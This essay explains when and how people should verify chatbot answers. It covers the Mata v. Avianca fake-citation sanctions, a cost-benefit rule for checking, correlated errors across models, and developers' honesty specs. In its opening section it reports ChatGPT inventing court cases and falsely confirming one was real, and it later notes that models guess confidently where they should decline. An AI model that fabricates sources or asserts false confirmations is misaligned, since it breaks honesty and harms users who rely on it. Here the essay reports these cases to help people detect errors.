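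*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous, and Judge P. Kevin Castel's 2023 opinion describes the case in unusual detail. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, so Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that point, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. ChatGPT invented them. Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, and he did not check the citations. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. When the judge ordered copies of the cases, the two lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese*, was real, and it had answered yes.

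In June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every real judge named on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them.

### Why professionals did not check

Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it. His firm's research service had limited coverage of federal cases, so he thought the decision was unpublished or hard to get. He testified that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine and never imagined that it could make up a case. If it had been a search engine, failing to find the case elsewhere would have been weak evidence against the citation. His mistake about ChatGPT led him to misread the failed search.

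Few lawyers can plausibly give that explanation now. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem persists despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Three other explanations fit the later cases better.

Invented citations look real. In an Arizona case, a brief cited 19 cases, and the judge found 12 of them "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Cronkite News (2025) describes three that did not exist but had case numbers and the initials of real Arizona judges. A lawyer who skims a list for anything odd will miss such citations, but searching for the case numbers would show that the cases do not exist.

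Lawyers also divide the work, so each may assume that another has checked it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third said that he had received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. LoDuca had likewise relied on Schwartz, whom he had known for years, and in both cases the trusted colleague had relied on a chatbot.

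Finally, a lawyer may believe that the research tool has already checked the cases. Some legal databases now include assistants that retrieve real cases before they answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in a 2025 article, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), that these assistants still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests. Access to a legal database therefore helps only if the lawyer opens the case itself.

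These explanations come mostly from people facing punishment, who would rather seem naive or rushed than indifferent. Some explanations are blunter. In a 2024 case that Charlotin lists, a lawyer admitted drafting a motion with AI without verifying the citations. The court imposed a $2,500 sanction and made the lawyer report it to the state bar.

Some penalties have since been much heavier. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases, but she had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other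 Ethics Violations* (2026).

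## Deciding when to check an answer

Whether to check an answer depends on $p$, the chance that it is right, $L$, the harm from acting on it if it is wrong, and $c$, the time or money needed for a check that would catch the error. A lawyer can look up a case number in a few minutes, and citing an invented case can cost thousands of dollars or end a career. Someone who asks a chatbot how long a film lasts loses very little by believing a wrong answer.

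A person who acts without checking loses $L$ with probability $1-p$, which is $(1-p)L$ on average. A person who checks pays $c$ every time and avoids that loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose an answer has probability $p=0.97$ of being correct and checking it takes two minutes. If a wrong closing time for a shop would waste 10 minutes, the average loss from not checking is 0.3 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. If a wrong rule about a permit would create two eight-hour days of extra work, or 960 minutes, the average loss is 28.8 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. The two options break even when an error would waste about 67 minutes.

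This is similar to the threshold at which a model should abstain, except that the user can also check the answer rather than act on it or ignore it. $L$ should include harm to other people, so the same figure may need no check in a private note but a careful check on a page that thousands will read.

Few checks catch every error. If a check catches only a share $d$ of them, it is worth making when

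$$d\,(1-p)\,L > c$$

In the permit example, a check would still be well worth the time if it caught only half of the errors. Even a quick check is a waste of time if it catches almost none.

Some people already reason roughly like this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 51% of participants reported checking answers selectively and 38% said they always checked. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer looked illogical. Whether an answer looks illogical is a weak guide, because hallucinations usually look plausible. The 38% figure is hard to reconcile with Pew's browsing data, in which people rarely clicked a link in Google's AI summaries, although the two studies covered different people and situations.

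### Reliability on the question at hand

The hardest quantity to estimate is $p$, and a model's average accuracy can be badly misleading. Suppose that 90% of someone's questions are common ones, which a model answers correctly 99% of the time, and 10% are rare ones, which it answers correctly 59% of the time. Its average accuracy is

$$0.9\times 0.99+0.1\times 0.59=0.95$$

If a check takes two minutes and each error wastes 30, checking is worthwhile for the rare questions, where the average loss is $0.41\times 30$, or about 12 minutes. Applying the overall error rate to every question would lead a user never to check, because $0.05\times 30$ is only 1.5 minutes. The table shows the total time spent on checks and lost to errors for 100 questions, assuming checks catch every error.

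| What the user checks | Time spent checking | Time lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 min | 150 min | 150 min |
| Everything | 200 min | 0 min | 200 min |
| Only the rare questions | 20 min | 27 min | 47 min |

Nobody sorts questions perfectly, but a user who recognised only half of the rare ones would lose about 99 minutes in total, much less than by checking everything or nothing.

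Users can look for some signs of a low $p$ before they read the answer:

| Sign | Probably safe | Worth suspecting |
|---|---|---|
| How widely is the fact recorded? | The capital of Portugal | A minor painter's birthday |
| How recent or local is it? | The boiling point of ethanol | A county's registration deadline |
| Does the question presume something that may be false? | When did the Second World War end? | Where did the Delta Air train crash happen? |

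A search helps with recent facts, but it can also turn up last year's rule, as the Arizona voting deadline shows. People may misjudge how widely something is recorded, since a fact that everyone in a village knows may appear on only one web page.

Test scores can give a rough error rate for harder questions. About 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers to the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience were wrong. If a user's question is about as hard as those, a two-minute check is worthwhile when an error would waste more than about 15 minutes.

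### Opening the source

For a lookup question, the best check is usually to open the page the assistant cites and find the fact there. This takes a minute or two, and it catches pages the assistant misread and citations that don't support the answer. It doesn't catch an error on the page itself, so when a lot depends on the answer, it is better to go to the organisation that sets the rule or keeps the record.

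A long answer may contain too many claims to check them all. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person with limited time who questions a model and checks the details it supplies. Several small checks can work better than one attempt to judge the whole claim, provided that each is easy to carry out correctly. Suppose that a false conclusion survives each check of a detail half the time, and a true one survives 97% of the time. With four independent checks, the chances of accepting them are

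$$0.5^4\approx 6\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.97^4\approx 89\%$$

Further checks would let through fewer false conclusions but reject more true ones, so more checking isn't always better. The guarantees don't require the model to be honest, but they depend on how often people carry out such checks correctly. Nobody has yet measured this for the method, because the simulations used only language models.

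A user could also have a program do the checking. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fake references. One tool that relied only on the DOI, an article's permanent identifier, caught 57% of the fakes in the first of three difficulty tiers but only 12% and 9% in the other two. Language models cost far more to run than such simple tools, and they raise false alarms, which matter more when fakes are rare. If a checker flagged 90% of fake references and 10% of real ones, 90% of its flags would be correct when half of the references were fake, but only about 16% would be when 2% were fake. *HALLMARK* therefore recommends language models mainly where errors are common, or where a person will review what they flag.

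### Asking the same model again

Asking the question again in a new conversation takes seconds. The user learns much less from matching answers than from differing ones, which show that at least one answer is wrong and give the user good reason to look further.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected by asking models the same questions 50 times each. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about as accurate, so its consistency was a somewhat better guide to whether it was right. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these questions were far harder than most questions people ask, so the 48% figure doesn't apply to everyday use. However, Kelly and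 colleagues found the same weakness in the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Reversing a question tests an answer more thoroughly than repeating it. Someone who wants to know which of two people died first can ask, in separate conversations, whether A died before B and whether A died after B. If the model says "yes" to both, the user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing who died first.

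*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses such pairs of opposite claims to find mistakes that two models share. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those pairs both also accept the true one. The contradiction exposes six of the ten shared errors. In the other four, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks exactly like a correct answer. Across several datasets, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

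### Asking another model

A second model can catch errors that the first repeats every time, but only if it doesn't share them. Suppose that two models are each right 90% of the time, that both fail on the same 6% of questions, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Each model then fails alone on another 4%, so 100 questions divide as follows:

| Outcome | Questions | Do the models agree? |
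|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86 | Yes |
| Only the first right | 4 | No |
| Only the second right | 4 | No |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3.6 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.4 | No |

The chance that an agreed answer is right is

$$\frac{86}{86+3.6}\approx 96\%$$

When the two models agree, the chance of error falls from 10% to 4%. That is a useful gain, but if their errors were independent, both would fail on only 1% of questions and an agreed answer would be right more than 99% of the time. Disagreement is more informative. The first model is right only 38% of the time when the two differ, so a user who looks up just those 10.4 questions in every 100 will catch 6.4 of its 10 errors.

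How realistic is a shared failure rate of 6%? For two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, Gorbett and colleagues use the formula

$$P(\text{both wrong})=e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If both models are wrong on 10% of questions and fail together on 6%, their errors have a correlation of about 0.56. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average correlation of 0.46 between pairs of 15 models on a mixture of standard tests, and 0.38 on a harder one. At 0.46, the models in the example would fail together on about 5% of questions and an agreed answer would be right 96.5% of the time, so the example is only slightly pessimistic.

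The assumption that models often give the same wrong answer also has support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models even when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. That pair is extreme, and the models are old. The finding about accuracy is more troubling, because the models people most want for a second opinion may also be the most likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

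Models also commonly share errors on factual questions, though how often varies by model. *HalluScore* (2026) measured the overlap between the questions on which two models hallucinated. It reached 69.8% for a pair of Qwen models and 65.8% for a pair of DeepSeek models, but was often below 35% for GPT-5 and most other models.

Checking an answer with a model from a different company may be only slightly better than using one from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But both models accepted a false statement almost as often, in 8.9% of cases compared with 9.8%, and another way of reading the activity reversed that order. A model's own error rate affects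 the result at least as much as where it comes from, so an accurate second model may be a better choice than a weaker one from another company. When the researchers used written answers instead, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false in unusually bad cases, so agreement between two models can be weak evidence that an answer is correct.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, so neither a vote among them nor a program that chose the best model for each problem could have scored above 94.8%. Chen found that combining models rarely beats the best single one unless there is some way to tell which model to believe on a particular question. These tests covered mathematics, science and programming, where a model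 can work out an answer, so the figures may differ for arbitrary facts.

Sometimes a model's answer is marked wrong because the answer key is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But for most of the 160 questions that every model got wrong, the key was right.

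### Combining cheap and expensive checks

Asking a model again is quicker than opening a source, so it makes sense to ask again first and use the result to decide whether to open the source. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, using what they call weak and strong verification. Their method accepts the answer, rejects it or runs the strong check, depending on the result of the weak one. In experiments on mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, it came close to the reliability of using the strong check every time, with much less effort.

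A user can do something similar with two chatbots, looking up an answer only when they disagree. In the example with two models, each answer the user doesn't look up has a 4% chance of being wrong. If a check takes two minutes, skipping it is reasonable when a mistake would waste less than about 50 minutes. For a drug dose, the user should go straight to the source, because no amount of agreement between chatbots would make the remaining risk small enough.

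### Answers that a machine can check

Some answers can be verified so thoroughly that their source's reliability hardly matters. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written refutation. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

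A court case invented by a model can look right to a hurried lawyer, but Lean's proof checker rejects a proof with an invalid step, however convincing the step looks. The $p$ in the checking rule could be very low, because the checker will accept only a valid proof even after a thousand failed attempts. Trust then depends on the checking program and on whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A mathematician still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

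More ordinary answers can also be easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A programmer can check a model's code by running it, although tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Nobody can work out a painter's birthday from other facts, so checking it requires finding a record. A proof can't settle a question of advice either, because it can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions fit the person asking.

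### What developers say models should do

Users could estimate $p$ more easily if models reliably indicated which answers were doubtful. The leading developers say they want this. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". It should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the position of an official body. Askell and Carlsmith also count deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone, so hedging everything wouldn't meet the standard.

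Askell and Carlsmith want people to be able to trust what Claude tells them, but they also ask Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on it, because a model that talks to so many people could make their views more alike or leave them too dependent on AI. These aims are compatible if people trust the model more on questions it answers reliably. For example, a model can name a national capital directly but refer someone who asks about an election deadline to the election office.

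OpenAI's Model Spec likewise treats openness about uncertainty as part of honesty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which, according to Newsroom America, also calls for models to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and to do work people can rely on. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update in August had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

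A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had said more bluntly in its Model Spec that users should not rely solely on the model's response on sensitive matters such as law, medicine and money. In one of the Spec's examples, someone gets dizzy on standing up. A good reply explains the likely cause, mentions other possible causes and says when to see a doctor, while a bad one just names a condition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases.

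### How far behaviour matches

Both companies concede that their models may not behave as intended. Askell and Carlsmith's document warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) partly measured how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations, each with a description of an acceptable response. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

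These scores cover the whole Spec as it stood in March 2026, including instructions about style and format. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for uncertainty, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that a model admits its uncertainty 87% of the time. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The conversations were simple and not designed to trick the models.

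Tests of factual questions offer more direct evidence, with mixed results. Leading models often guessed when they should have declined, both in AA-Omniscience and in the experiment with stated penalties, but GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was about right on the chart-reading test. A user can take an admission of doubt seriously, but an answer given without one may still be wrong.

### Whether checking removes the benefit

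In the example with common and rare questions, the user did best by checking one answer in ten. If every answer needed a check, there would be a strong case for people to look everything up themselves instead of asking a model.

Even when every answer needs a check, asking a model first can save time, because confirming an answer is often much quicker than finding it. Let $a$ be the time it takes to ask the model and $s$ the time it takes to find the answer without it. A user who asks, checks, and starts from scratch if the answer is wrong spends $a+c+(1-p)s$ on average. This is less than $s$ when

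$$p>\frac{a+c}{s}$$

Suppose a tenant wants to know which section of a housing law covers deposits. Asking a model takes one minute, reading the section it names takes two, and finding the right section without help would take 30. Asking and then checking saves time if the model names the right section in more than 10% of cases. If it is right in 97% of cases, the tenant spends just under four minutes on average instead of 30. If finding the section without help would take only three minutes, asking and then checking saves nothing, and the tenant may as well search the law directly.

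The objection is also right about work that takes as long to check as to do. Someone who asks for a summary of twenty reports can confirm a few figures quickly, but may have to read all twenty to find out whether the summary left out the most important point. Advice can be just as hard to check. A person choosing between two jobs can check the tax rates and the length of the commute but has no quick way to test the recommendation. Someone with a worrying symptom may need to call a nurse to catch a missing detail, which takes longer than opening a link but is well worth doing when the possible harm is large.

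Researchers know little about how much effort checking takes in practice. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that most work on verification concerns high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and that the cumulative burden of routine checks has had less attention. This burden probably falls unevenly. A model's answers are less reliable for places and languages that its training data covers poorly, so people who ask about those places or in those languages have to check more often. They may also have fewer good sources to check against.
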